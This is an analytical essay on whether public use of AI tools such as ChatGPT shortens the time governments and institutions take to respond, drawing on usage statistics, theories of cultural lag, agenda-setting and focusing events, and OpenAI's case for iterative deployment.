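# Does public use of AI tools speed up institutional and policy response?

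## The question and how a response is measured

Some AI developers and scholars hold that governments, courts, schools and firms respond to a new AI capability sooner when the public can use it than when it stays in a laboratory. This idea has been tested in practice on a large scale since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone with a web browser could try.

If public use of AI tools does speed up institutional response, developers and governments would act differently. A developer with a finished model would have a reason beyond revenue to release it early, because legislators and school boards would do nothing about the model while it was held back. A government would expect its institutions to start work once a tool became popular, so it would put its limited effort into preparing for capabilities that few voters had tried. If the claim is false, early release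 brings misuse sooner without bringing preparation sooner, and a government that waits for its citizens to get used to a tool before acting loses that time.

### Exposure and hands-on use

Exposure means any contact the public has with a capability, whether through using it, reading about it or being affected by someone else's use. Hands-on use is the narrower case in which a person operates the tool. A man who loses his savings to a caller using a clone of his granddaughter's voice has been exposed to voice cloning but hasn't used it. The same is true of someone who reads about the fraud in a newspaper, or a minister who watches a company's engineers clone a voice.

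Of these, only hands-on use by the public requires a public release. A developer can brief journalists and show a model to officials while keeping it on its own servers, or can give it to a few selected organisations, which is known as restricted release. If a demonstration prompted a ministry to act as quickly as a million users do, the argument for public release would be much weaker. Harm is harder to classify because somebody must have the tool before the harm can happen, so a release might speed up the response by harming people. The claim would then be true, but developers would be unlikely to promote it.

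Some contact with AI is hard to classify as use. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026, in which 60% said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results and another 10% were not sure whether they did. People can read these summaries without choosing to use AI, and they learn little about what the model would do with a different request. Reading them is probably closer to reading the news than to using a chatbot.

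### How many people use AI

OpenAI publishes a count of weekly ChatGPT users. It reported 100 million in November 2023 and 200 million in August 2024, according to Reuters' *OpenAI says ChatGPT's weekly users have grown to 200 million*. CTV News reported that the company reached 900 million weekly users in late February 2026 and announced more than one billion active users on 31 July. At its developer conference in September, OpenAI gave a figure of 1.2 billion.

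The number of people is probably lower than 1.2 billion. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic researchers counted logged-in users by account and logged-out users by browser cookie. Someone who has two accounts, or who clears their cookies and comes back, can be counted twice. It is unclear whether OpenAI still counts exactly this way.

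Microsoft instead estimates the share of the world's population aged 15 to 64 that uses AI tools from any of several companies. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) put the share at 17.8% for the first quarter of 2026. For the second quarter, the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) gives 18.8%, with 28.8% in the richer "Global North" and 16.2% in the "Global South". About 5.3 billion people are of working age, so 18.8% is roughly one billion users across all the tools, fewer than OpenAI reports for ChatGPT alone. Part of the difference is surely undercounting by Microsoft, whose measure covers only selected websites and apps and, as Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) notes, leaves out AI features inside other software. OpenAI may also count some people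 more than once.

The best series for the United States comes from surveys. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), 49% of adults said in February 2026 that they use chatbots, compared with 33% in August 2024 who had ever used one. The change in wording should, if anything, hide some of the growth, because a person who tried a chatbot once and gave up could say yes to the old question and no to the new one. ChatGPT use alone rose from 18% of adults in July 2023 to 44%. Yet Microsoft puts AI use among working-age Americans at only 31.3% in the first quarter of 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites 53% adoption of generative AI within three years, but that figure comes from a survey of people aged 18 to 64 and does not describe the whole world. Anyone relating AI use to policy has to choose one of these numbers, and the choice can change the level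 of use, the supposed cause, by twenty percentage points.

National averages also leave out differences between age groups. Gottfried and colleagues found that 57% of adults under 50 use ChatGPT, compared with 28% of those 50 and over, and that about three quarters of people aged 65 and over never use any chatbot. Many senior legislators and judges are 65 or over. If public use speeds up response because officials learn from using the tools themselves, the relevant share may be much lower than the national one. The national figure is the better guide if officials are instead influenced by voters, constituents' letters and their grandchildren.

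What people learn about AI tools from using them depends on what they use them for. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sorted a representative sample of conversations by topic and found that practical guidance, information-seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of them, with programming a small share. By July 2025, more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work. A person who asks for recipes and help with a difficult email learns that the tool writes fluently, but not whether it can break into a company's network. Wide use can therefore leave the public unfamiliar with the capabilities that worry security officials most. The range of uses does grow with practice, however. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users had tried twice as many kinds of task as in their first weeks.

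### The stages of a response

"Respond", like "use", can mean several things. An institution's response has five stages, each with its own date. Attention begins when officials start to discuss the matter, for instance in a hearing or a speech. A proposal is a bill, a draft regulation or a draft school policy, and enactment is its formal adoption. Application begins when the rule becomes binding, which may be years after enactment. Enforcement begins when an authority first acts against someone for breaking the rule.

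Hearings, laws and regulations need separate counts, and Stanford HAI lists US congressional hearings, legislative records and regulations under separate headings. A committee can hold a hearing in one afternoon, while a regulation can take years. A legislature can also hold many hearings without passing a law.

The response gap is the time between a capability's appearance and an institution's response to it. It is the practical, countable side of what the sociologist William Ogburn called cultural lag, the delay with which laws and customs adjust to technology. Taking application as the end point, the gap is a sum:

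response gap = (capability to public access) + (access to attention) + (attention to proposal) + (proposal to enactment) + (enactment to application)

Enforcement would add a sixth interval. Some intervals can be negative. If a committee held its first hearing on a capability before anyone outside the laboratory could use it, the second interval is negative, and hands-on use of that tool cannot have caused that hearing.

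Writing the gap as a sum shows how a real effect can fail to show up in the total. Suppose a country passes a law against voice-cloning fraud. The numbers below are invented and are in months.

| Interval | Few people use the tool | Many people use it | Many people use it, and parliament votes on a fixed calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to public access | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Access to attention | 8 | 2 | 2 |
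| Attention to proposal | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Proposal to enactment | 14 | 14 | 19 |
| Enactment to application | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Total | 56 | 50 | 55 |

Hands-on use cuts the wait for attention by three quarters. If nothing else changes, the law applies six months sooner, which shortens the total time by about a tenth. But if parliament takes up bills of this kind only at set times of the year, the bill could arrive six months earlier and then wait five months in a queue, so the law would apply only one month sooner out of 56. A researcher who counted speeches would then find a large effect, while one who used the date of application would find almost none, and both measurements would be correct. Most of the time goes into the last two intervals, and it is not obvious how using a chatbot would affect a two-year transition period.

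The measured effect of early release also depends on when the clock starts. If the developer in the last column released its tool immediately, the first interval would fall from six months to zero and the others would stay the same. The response gap measured from the capability would shrink from 55 months to 49. But fraudsters would also get the tool six months earlier, and the gap measured from public access would still be 49 months, with voice cloning on the market and no law in force against its misuse. Early release shortens this unprotected period only if it shortens one of the later intervals, by giving people experience that they would otherwise have got more slowly.

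### Actual timing minus counterfactual timing

The causal question is a subtraction:

effect of exposure = date of the actual response − date of the response without the exposure

A negative answer means that exposure brought the response forward. In the invented country, going from the first column to the last gives 55 − 56, or minus one month. In the real world, only the first of these two dates, the one with exposure, is on record. The second is the counterfactual, when the response would have come without exposure, and it has to be estimated.

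The counterfactual also has to be specified. "Without the exposure" might mean that no company ever released a capable chatbot, that OpenAI held ChatGPT back and a rival released something similar four months later, or that the models stayed in the laboratory while journalists wrote about them and officials saw demonstrations. In the second case, OpenAI's decision probably shifted no law by much more than four months, even if hands-on use has a large effect in general. A developer deciding whether to release its next model needs to estimate that smaller effect, but finding out whether public use speeds up institutions at all requires a comparison with a world where the public had no access.

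The commercial version of the claim implicitly relies on the same subtraction. When OpenAI announced its millionth business customer, it wrote that companies' trial projects are shorter because so many people already know ChatGPT. This presumably means shorter than they would have been at the same companies if their staff had never seen a chatbot. The claim is plausible, but the comparison is hypothetical, and OpenAI has a product to sell.

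Researchers normally estimate a counterfactual from a comparison group, but ChatGPT launched almost everywhere at once. If it had reached half the American states in 2022 and the other half in 2024, researchers could compare what their legislatures did in between. The closest available comparison is with countries where ChatGPT does not operate, but officials there still read the news, and people can use other chatbots. Data on these countries are also poor. OpenAI excludes them from its regional figures, and Our World in Data warns that Microsoft's estimates are less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China.

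That leaves before-and-after comparisons, which suffer badly from confounding. Confounding occurs when something else that changed along with the supposed cause also affects the outcome. Models became much more capable after 2022. Worldwide corporate investment in AI rose from $201 billion in 2023 to $253 billion in 2024 and $582 billion in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. The share of Americans who told Pew Research Center that they had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 48% in February 2026. A legislator who introduced an AI bill in 2025 may have been responding to constituents' use of chatbots, the newest models' abilities, or a data centre in the district.

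The confounders did not all change at the same time, which makes their effects a little easier to separate. Total investment peaked at $361 billion in 2021 and was still falling in 2023, so a general investment boom is a poor explanation for what officials did in the first year after ChatGPT, though it is a much better explanation for what they did in 2025.

Press coverage is harder to account for because it is partly a result of use. Journalists wrote about ChatGPT largely because people were using it. An analyst who controls for coverage to isolate the effect of hands-on use will miss any effect that use has through the press, but without that control, the estimate will include the effects of stories that reporters would have written anyway.

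Comparing countries where many people use AI with countries where few do would not reliably show whether public use speeds up policy. Stanford HAI reports that use rises strongly with income per head, and rich countries also tend to have more regulators and better-staffed ministries, so they might well write AI rules first even if their citizens didn't use AI. The United Arab Emirates is an exception to the income pattern, with 70.1% of working-age people using AI, far more than its income predicts. But a government that encourages its citizens to take up AI may also write AI policy early, in which case policy would be driving use.

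### A constant gap in months can still widen

Even if none of this were a problem, and somebody showed that institutions take as long to respond as they did ten years ago, they could still be falling further behind. If a measure of capability, such as the length of the tasks that a model can complete, doubles every *d* months, then it grows by a factor of 2^(*G*/*d*) over a response gap of *G* months. With a gap of 24 months and a doubling time of 12, systems are four times as capable by this measure when a rule takes effect as those that prompted it. If the doubling time is six months, the factor is 16. To bring it back to four, the institution would have to respond in 12 months, and the one month that hands-on use saved in the invented country would make little difference.

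Stanford HAI's *AI Index* (2026) describes a widening gap between what AI can do and how well prepared people are to manage it. That gap can widen even if legislatures are working at their usual speed or somewhat faster. How much harm this does depends on the kind of rule. A list of named tools that pupils may not use for homework can be obsolete by the start of term, while a ban on defrauding people with a cloned voice still applies when the cloning gets better.

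## Theories of why institutions lag behind technology and what makes them act

### Cultural lag

Ogburn introduced the idea of cultural lag in *Social Change* (1922) and tried to measure the lag in years. He distinguished material culture, which is physical things such as houses, factories and machines, from adaptive culture, which is the customs, laws and institutions through which people adjust to those things. Ogburn argued that material culture usually changes first. The old rules then stay in force, sometimes for decades, although they no longer fit.

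His main example is the law on industrial accidents in the United States. When most people farmed or worked with hand tools, accidents at work were rare, and an injured worker could sue whoever had been careless. Machines made accidents common, and over the nineteenth century the courts ruled that an employer owed nothing if the worker had accepted the ordinary risks of the job by taking it, if the worker's own carelessness had played a part, or if a fellow employee had caused the accident. Some states later passed laws that made it easier to sue, but these helped few people. In New York, which had such a law, insurers paid out on only one reported injury in eight in the first decade of the twentieth century. Workers' compensation laws eventually replaced lawsuits with almost automatic payments.

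Ogburn measured the lag from when workers' compensation laws were first needed to when states adopted them. He chose 1915 as the adoption date because five states had such laws in force at the start of 1912, 22 had them by 1915, and 42 of the 48 had them by January 1922. The date of need was harder to set because nobody had counted accidents in the first factories. The census recorded about 3.5 million men in industrial work in 1870. Ogburn applied a death rate of one per thousand, which he had worked out from 1913 figures, and estimated 3,500 deaths in 1870, along with about 100,000 injuries that kept a man from work for four weeks or more. He thought this was already enough to justify compensation, so he dated the need to between 1850 and 1870, which gave a lag of about half a century.

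This case suggests that exposure alone isn't enough to make institutions act. By Ogburn's estimate, industrial accidents killed 300,000 men between 1870 and 1910 and disabled men in another 39 million cases, mostly for a short time. State legislatures did little in those forty years, even though Germany's 1884 compensation scheme gave them a model. Then nearly all of them acted within about ten years. Long experience of accidents may have been necessary, but it doesn't explain why the laws came when they did.

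Ogburn offered several reasons for delay, and using AI would plausibly weaken only some of them. Somebody has to invent the new rule. Legislatures have to meet, which most American state legislatures then did only every two years. The people who need the change are often a minority, while everyone's representatives vote on it and somebody else pays. Rules are also tied to other customs that haven't changed, and people are attached to old institutions for their own sake. Wide use might help with the minority problem, because a tool that half of all adults use is familiar to people in every class, but it doesn't change how often legislatures meet. Ogburn also wrote that in a democracy people must become familiar with a proposed reform before they will approve it, and someone can use a chatbot every day without having heard of a plan to license chatbots.

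Ogburn also thought that the institutions in closest contact with a technology adjust first, which is why corporations reorganised around industrial machinery before city governments did. If he was right, firms and schools whose staff and pupils use AI should change their rules before legislatures do. It would count against him if legislatures regularly moved first. He accepted that a society might adapt before a material change arrived, but said this would take "a very high degree of planning, prediction and control".

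Critics have accused Ogburn of technological determinism, the view that technology drives social change. LibreTexts' *Ogburn's Theory* distinguishes a hard version, in which technology governs how society is organised, from a soft one that leaves people some choice over the outcome. Ogburn was closer to the soft version, since he accepted that changes in science or religion could come first and change material things. Still, his scheme makes it easy to overlook how society shapes technology, as when copyright law affects what developers can train a model on.

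A more serious problem is that nobody can say when a lag has closed. Ogburn admitted that no adjustment is ever perfect and that an existing law will seem to lag as soon as somebody thinks of a better one. The sociologist C. Wright Mills objected in 1959 that calling something a lag presents a judgement about what ought to change as a statement about time. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* attributes the idea's long popularity to this feature, which let social scientists take sides while appearing only to measure. The response gap partly avoids this problem because it ends on the date a rule starts to apply, which anyone can look up. But a rule in force can still be useless, so a short gap doesn't prove that an institution has adapted. Continual technical change also opens new lags while old ones close, as the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn* points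 out.

### Knowledge and control

Ogburn's account doesn't explain why a government can't act earlier. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, offered an explanation in 1980 that is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, a government can change it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time its effects are clear, change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming", in Collingridge's words as quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012).

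*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that the effects of a new technology become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into social and economic life. These same steps make it hard to remove. Suppose a hospital uses a chatbot to draft discharge letters. After a year, its managers know how often the chatbot gets a dose wrong, which no laboratory test could have shown as well. But by then the hospital has redesigned its forms around the chatbot and stopped hiring typists, so it depends on the tool.

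A small calculation shows what this does to timing. Let *K* be the number of users at which officials know enough to write a sensible rule, and *C* the number at which changing the tool has become too costly. If the number of users doubles every *d* months, the time available for informed and affordable control is

time available = *d* × log₂(*C*/*K*)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *K* is 50 million and *C* is 400 million. Use then has to double three times to get from *K* to *C*. If it doubles every nine months, as OpenAI's count of ChatGPT users did between November 2023 and August 2024, officials have 27 months to act. If it doubles every three months, they have nine. Rapid uptake therefore brings the useful knowledge sooner but leaves less time to act on it. A rule that takes 18 months to write and apply would be in time only in the slower case. If *C* is smaller than *K*, there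 is no good time to act.

The dilemma probably applies less strictly to some AI tools than to motorways or power stations. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can change it for every user overnight, so some corrections stay easy even with a billion users. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, the company can't change their copies. Habits and business plans are also harder to change than software, and users and firms may resist a rule that takes away something they rely on. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can reverse if they prove mistaken, which amounts to raising *C* in the calculation. Developers who release models in steps make the related argument that what society learns from one model can inform the treatment of the next.

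Legal scholars also describe a pacing problem, in which technology changes faster and faster while legislatures, agencies and courts work at their old speed or more slowly. This is distinct from Collingridge's dilemma, which would remain even if a parliament could pass laws in an afternoon, because lawmakers wouldn't know what to pass. Even if they understood a tool perfectly on the day of its release, they would still need time to consult, vote and let firms comply.

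Wide public use of AI tools should reduce officials' ignorance much more than it speeds up procedure. If Collingridge is right, it should shorten the wait for officials' attention and a first proposal, but this benefit should fade as people come to depend on the tools. Evidence against his reasoning would be that officials learn as much from a private demonstration as from a million users, or that rules become easier to adopt as a tool becomes more common. If the pacing problem is the main obstacle, wide use should make little difference to the time between a rule's proposal and its application. If that time were clearly shorter where use is high, it would be evidence that procedure is more flexible than the legal scholars suppose.

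### Public attention and how long it lasts

Officials can neglect a problem for decades even when it is well understood, as the accident laws show. Political scientists explain this partly by the limited size of the policy agenda, the set of problems that officials are seriously attending to at a given time. Issues gain or lose a place on the agenda through a process called agenda-setting, and much of the research on it began with a question about the public's priorities.

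During the 1968 presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues concerned them most. They compared the answers with the previous month's coverage in the newspapers, magazines and television news available in the town, and found that the voters' priorities closely matched those of the news. McCombs counts more than 300 later studies around the world in *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*. In the vast majority of their comparisons, the correlation between the news's ranking of issues and the public's was at least +0.50, where +1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation.

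A correlation of this kind can also arise if journalists write about what already worries their readers, but experiments suggest this is not the whole explanation. When Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder showed people television news with heavy coverage of an issue such as inflation or defence, those people then gave the issue more weight in judging the president. So coverage can change what people consider important, though its influence has limits. McCombs gives the example of the Clinton-Lewinsky scandal, which American news organisations covered relentlessly while most of the public did not judge the president's performance by it.

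McCombs explains such differences by a person's need for orientation, which depends on how relevant a topic seems and how uncertain the person is about it. The need is low when a topic seems irrelevant, moderate when it seems relevant but well understood, and high when it seems relevant and confusing. The correlation between newspapers' priorities and people's own was +0.29 among those with a low need, +0.59 among those with a moderate need, and +0.68 among those with a high need.

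Trying a chatbot probably makes AI relevant to people who had ignored it and, with practice, makes them less uncertain about it, or at least makes them feel less uncertain. News about AI should therefore influence new users most, because they find the subject relevant but are still uncertain, and experienced users somewhat less. If McCombs and Shaw are right, mass use should speed up public attention, mainly while coverage is heavy. Evidence that concern about AI rose with use in places where coverage hadn't changed would count against this. Their theory also covers only public attention, so it gives no reason to expect that a bill will be introduced or passed.

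Agenda-setting theory is also hard to apply to hands-on use, because its studies usually ask people to name the most important problem facing the country. A person who enjoys using ChatGPT may pay more attention to AI but be less inclined to call it a problem.

Anthony Downs's *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) describes how public attention to a problem rises and falls in five stages. In the first, the problem exists and may alarm experts, but the public takes little notice. In the second, dramatic events or other triggers bring "alarmed discovery" and confidence that the government can fix the problem quickly. In the third, people gradually realise what a solution would cost and that many of them benefit from the arrangements causing the problem. In the fourth, interest declines as people feel discouraged, threatened or bored, and another issue usually takes the problem's place. In the last,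 attention is low but can briefly return.

Downs wrote that conditions are usually far worse before the public becomes interested in a problem than afterwards, so attention does not follow severity. He thought that the effort has lasting results even after interest fades, because programmes and agencies set up at the peak almost always survive. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the US government created for its "War on Poverty" in the 1960s. A successor agency replaced the office in 1975, but Head Start, the preschool programme that the office launched, still runs. More generally, the American government has tended to create and reorganise agencies in a policy area most actively when public concern is at its peak or just after.

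Downs expected the cycle mainly for problems that hurt a minority, that arise from arrangements benefiting a majority or a powerful minority, and that are no longer exciting to watch. AI arguably meets the first two conditions, since fraud victims and displaced workers are a minority and many people find the tools useful. The third is doubtful because developers keep releasing new models for journalists to write about. The share of Americans who tell Pew Research Center that they have heard a lot about AI has risen since 2022, which suggests that the cycle hasn't ended, although people can hear about AI without worrying about it.

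The third stage is the biggest problem for the claim that public use speeds up policy. One of Downs's examples was smog, which increased driving had caused. Smog was hard to reduce partly because millions of Americans didn't want to lose the mobility that driving gave them. If AI is similar, wide use should speed up attention and proposals at first, then make measures that require sacrifices less popular. The lasting effect would depend on whether a government sets up something durable during a single peak of attention, whose length is unknown. Attention that stays high for many years would be evidence against Downs, as would a peak that leaves no new institutions behind.

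Whether public attention seems to have gone through a cycle can depend on how researchers measure it. Resources for the Future, an American research institute, reviewed a decade of polls on the environment, the issue Downs had written about. Few people still named pollution as one of the country's biggest problems, but support for environmental protection had held up. So a fall in the number of people who name AI as their main worry wouldn't show that people had stopped wanting rules for it.

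### From attention to law

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains what has to happen inside government before attention leads to action. Kingdon described three streams that run largely independently. The problem stream contains the conditions competing for officials' notice. In the policy stream, specialists work on possible solutions, often for years before anyone asks for them. The politics stream includes elections, interest groups and politicians' sense of the national mood. Occasionally a recognised problem, an available solution and political will coincide, opening a policy window. Someone, whom Kingdon called a policy entrepreneur, then has to join the three before the window closes, and most windows close without a major change in policy.

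Mass AI use could directly affect two of Kingdon's streams. Complaints and usage statistics would enter the problem stream, and politicians who sense that voters care about AI would see a change in the national mood, which is part of the politics stream. But use doesn't supply the policy stream with workable proposals, such as a liability rule, and because attention moves on quickly, someone usually has to have prepared them beforehand. Kingdon's theory therefore implies that use should speed up attention in most places but enactment only where a solution is ready and the politics are favourable. Two countries with the same number of users could respond years apart because one of them already had a bill in committee. If places with prepared bills enacted laws no faster than places starting from nothing, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

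Kingdon also counted "the personal experience of a policy maker", which would include using AI tools, among the things that can push a problem forward, according to *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021). But course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare report his finding that personal experience tends to reinforce concerns officials already have and is rarely a major influence by itself. A senator who already worries about fraud might become more determined after hearing a clone of her own voice. There is less reason to expect a senator with no interest in AI to introduce a bill because he has started drafting speeches with it.

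His framework has trouble explaining long periods without policy change. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) observes that if so many things can put an issue on the agenda, it is odd that policy areas so often stay stable. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones tried to explain both the stability and the sudden changes in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) with a single theory, which they called punctuated equilibrium, a term borrowed from evolutionary biology.

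Baumgartner and Jones argued that a small group of officials, experts and businesses usually controls a policy area, an arrangement they called a policy monopoly. It depends on a favourable policy image, meaning a widely shared way of thinking about the subject, and those inside it tend to ignore information that doesn't fit. Most complaints therefore lead to small adjustments or to nothing. Sometimes, though, critics change the image. Politicians and courts that had left the subject alone then claim a role in it, which attracts more attention and brings in still more of them. Policy changes a great deal in a short time, after which new institutions become established and the area becomes quiet again.

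American nuclear power followed this pattern. For years, a few federal bodies and the industry controlled nuclear policy and presented it as scientific progress. After critics shifted attention to safety, other congressional committees, state governments and the courts became involved, and the old arrangement collapsed. The accident laws Ogburn discussed had similar timing, with decades of minor changes followed by a rush of legislation.

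If AI policy works as Baumgartner and Jones describe, doubling the number of users will usually have no visible effect on the law. In a few cases it will help change the image of the technology, and then attention, proposals and enactment could all speed up together. This would make the effect of use hard to detect, because a researcher who compared growth in users with the number of new laws each year might find nothing for several years and then a huge effect in one. If AI law instead grew in small, regular steps in proportion to use, that would be evidence against their theory.

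Their theory also suggests a drawback to early release. If a burst of law-making creates institutions that resist change, a government that responds quickly to the first popular chatbots may be stuck for a long time with rules designed for those chatbots. The response gap would then be long for later tools, even though it was short for the first ones.

### Sudden harm

All of these theories allow a role for dramatic events. Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely, for anything from a disaster to a symbol that catches on. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defined the term precisely enough to study such events, and applied it to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Birkland defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and becomes known to officials and the public at virtually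 the same time. The harm must also be concentrated in a particular place or community. He said "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand whether an event will have much effect.

Crises that draw public attention sometimes lead to new laws. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings in the United States regularly draw intense attention but seldom change the law. DeLeo and colleagues suggest that on such divisive subjects each side uses the attention to promote its own account of the problem. They also cite research finding that a single event often isn't enough, and that opportunities for policy change arise after experience has accumulated over several events.

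Some researchers treat the launch of ChatGPT as a focusing event, and it partly fits the definition. The launch was sudden, and most politicians learned of it when everybody else did. It surely revealed a concentrated harm for schools that relied on take-home essays, but not for most of the population, who simply found it interesting. The growth in use that followed fits the definition poorly because it has been gradual and worldwide.

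The COVID-19 pandemic is a useful comparison because, like the spread of AI tools, it was gradual and worldwide. DeLeo and colleagues argue that it wasn't a focusing event in Birkland's sense, since it spread over weeks, affected the whole world and was known to health officials before the public. They measured attention by counting mentions of several new diseases in the Congressional Record, which prints what members say on the floor of Congress, for every quarter from 1995 to 2020. They report that each additional 1.7 million COVID-19 cases in a quarter went with almost 70% more entries. That figure is probably too low, because they appear to have read the model's coefficient of 0.706 directly as a percentage. In the usual version of such a model, that coefficient means entries roughly double.

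Congress also passed eleven laws on the pandemic between March and August 2020, the first of them two days after its introduction. So a problem that doesn't meet Birkland's definition can still get a very fast response when evidence of harm builds up quickly enough. But DeLeo and colleagues found that these laws mostly paid for tests, treatment and economic relief, and did little to change institutions to prevent another pandemic. Since their study ends within a year of the outbreak, it can't show whether Congress learned more later.

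Birkland's theory gives hands-on use a smaller role than the others do. Most Americans who demanded action on oil tankers had never been aboard one. If sudden harm moves officials to act, a serious accident with a model that only a few organisations can use should prompt about as strong a response as one with a popular chatbot, provided the public hears of it. Wide use would matter mainly by making accidents more likely and easier to understand. After such an event, attention should rise at once and soon decline, although any law passed in the meantime could last for decades. Evidence that officials responded just as quickly where no such event had occurred would count against Birkland's theory. If similar accidents drew similar responses whether or not the public had access to the tool, that would be evidence against the importance of hands-on use.

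### Predictions about mass AI use

None of these works gives a duration in months, so "short" and "long" in the table are relative to the time it takes to make a law.

| Theory | What wide use should speed up | For how long | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural lag (Ogburn) | Responses by firms and schools, ahead of legislatures | No set limit | Legislatures regularly adapt first |
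| Collingridge dilemma | Attention and first proposals | Until dependence makes change too costly | Demonstrations teach officials as much as wide use, or rules get easier to adopt as use grows |
| Pacing problem | Little after the proposal stage | Not applicable | Proposal to application takes much less time where use is high |
| Media agenda-setting (McCombs and Shaw) | Public attention only | While coverage is heavy | Concern rises with use where coverage hasn't changed |
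| Issue-attention cycle (Downs) | Attention and proposals, and the creation of new agencies | One peak | Attention stays high for many years, or the peak leaves no institutions |
| Three streams (Kingdon) | Attention widely, enactment only where a solution and political will exist | A short window | Prepared bills pass no faster than new ones |
| Punctuated equilibrium (Baumgartner and Jones) | Usually nothing, occasionally every stage up to enactment | A short burst, then long stability | Law grows in small steps in proportion to use |
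| Focusing events (Birkland) | Attention after sudden harm, sometimes enactment | Short, though laws may last | Officials act just as quickly without such an event |

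## The argument that early release gives society time to adapt

OpenAI's argument for early release starts from something Collingridge also believed, that people find out what a technology does largely by using it. The company calls its policy iterative deployment, which means releasing successive AI systems to the public in steps, partly so that society can adjust to each. OpenAI explained its reasoning in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), where AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that is generally smarter than humans. It returned to the subject in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). Its argument in the two posts is roughly this:

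1. AI becomes more capable through a series of increasingly useful systems, so today's system resembles the next one.
2. People and institutions cope better with gradual change than with sudden change.
3. They learn more from using a system than from hearing about it, partly because most expert predictions about AI have been wrong.
4. Mistakes cost less while the systems are weak.
5. Institutions will use the extra time to prepare.
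6. Release will not bring more dangerous systems forward by as much time as it gains.
7. Developers should therefore release their systems in steps.

OpenAI openly states its assumptions about progress, gradual change, experience and low early stakes. It says much less about whether institutions will use the time to adapt or whether release speeds up a race, but the conclusion depends on both.

Users also show a developer how its models fail. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI drew on data from the use of earlier models to make GPT-4 harder to trick into breaking its rules. That is a good reason to release models, but OpenAI's engineers can learn from this data while legislators may learn nothing from it.

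### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI had tried a more cautious approach in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs. The company worried that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. So it published the smallest of four versions in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) hoped the nine-month delay would give researchers time to guard against misuse and the public time to become a little less trusting of what it read.

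Adaptation was therefore already a goal in 2019. But OpenAI had the largest GPT-2 when it released the smallest, and it withheld the stronger model while others prepared. Under iterative deployment, people use a strong model while preparing for models that mostly don't exist yet. The practice doesn't always match this description. GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, three months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT with a weaker model.

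OpenAI now thinks its handling of GPT-2 suited a world where AI progress is discontinuous and AI goes from toy problems to changing the world in a single moment. In that world, all a developer can do is practise for that moment by treating weak systems as though they were dangerous. If progress is continuous, a developer can learn how to make the next system safe by watching people use the current one.

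Research groups at four institutions used the nine months to study how well people and software could detect GPT-2's text, how extremists might use the model and what biases it had. OpenAI monitored online forums and found people discussing misuse, but little sign that they could carry it out. Students at Brown University built and published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy wouldn't stop a motivated group. It is much less clear that the general public adapted, because GPT-2 was released as files for programmers and only a few websites let other people try it.

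A developer can also lose control of a staged release. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service before releasing the weights. The weights leaked 12 days later. Irene Solaiman, who recounts the case in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), notes that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

### Small steps and what they teach

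Releasing AI models in steps makes each change the public sees smaller without slowing development. Suppose that some ability of these models doubles every year. A developer that releases a model every six months improves on its last one by a factor of about 1.4 each time, while one that waits three years improves by a factor of eight. Either way, the developer has the same model after three years. A school or a tax office can surely cope better with the small steps, provided it has time to adjust to one before the next arrives.

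Society can cope with a change without acting on it, though. The theories of Birkland and of Baumgartner and Jones suggest that institutions respond to shocks but tolerate slow change. An example in OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) fits this fairly well. When AI passed the popular version of the Turing test, which requires a machine to pass for a human in conversation, daily life mostly went on as before, even though people had talked about this milestone for decades. OpenAI sees this as society evolving along with the technology, but it could equally mean that few people felt any need to prepare. If AI advances in steps that society can absorb comfortably, perhaps no single step will prompt legislation.

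People can learn some things from using AI tools that they can't learn from a description. Someone who has caught a chatbot inventing a court case will probably check the next chatbot's citations, and that habit stays useful as long as new models still make things up.

Lessons from using one model carry over badly when the next can do something new. Before GPT-4's launch, outside cybersecurity experts hired by OpenAI found that it could explain some flaws in computer code but was poor at building attacks that exploited them. Three years later, the company reported in *Pacing our model development* (2026) that it had slowed some of its most advanced training runs to work on safeguards, because its research pointed to future models with much greater abilities, including in cybersecurity. An official who judged AI's hacking ability by daily use of GPT-4 in 2023 would have been badly prepared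 for 2026.

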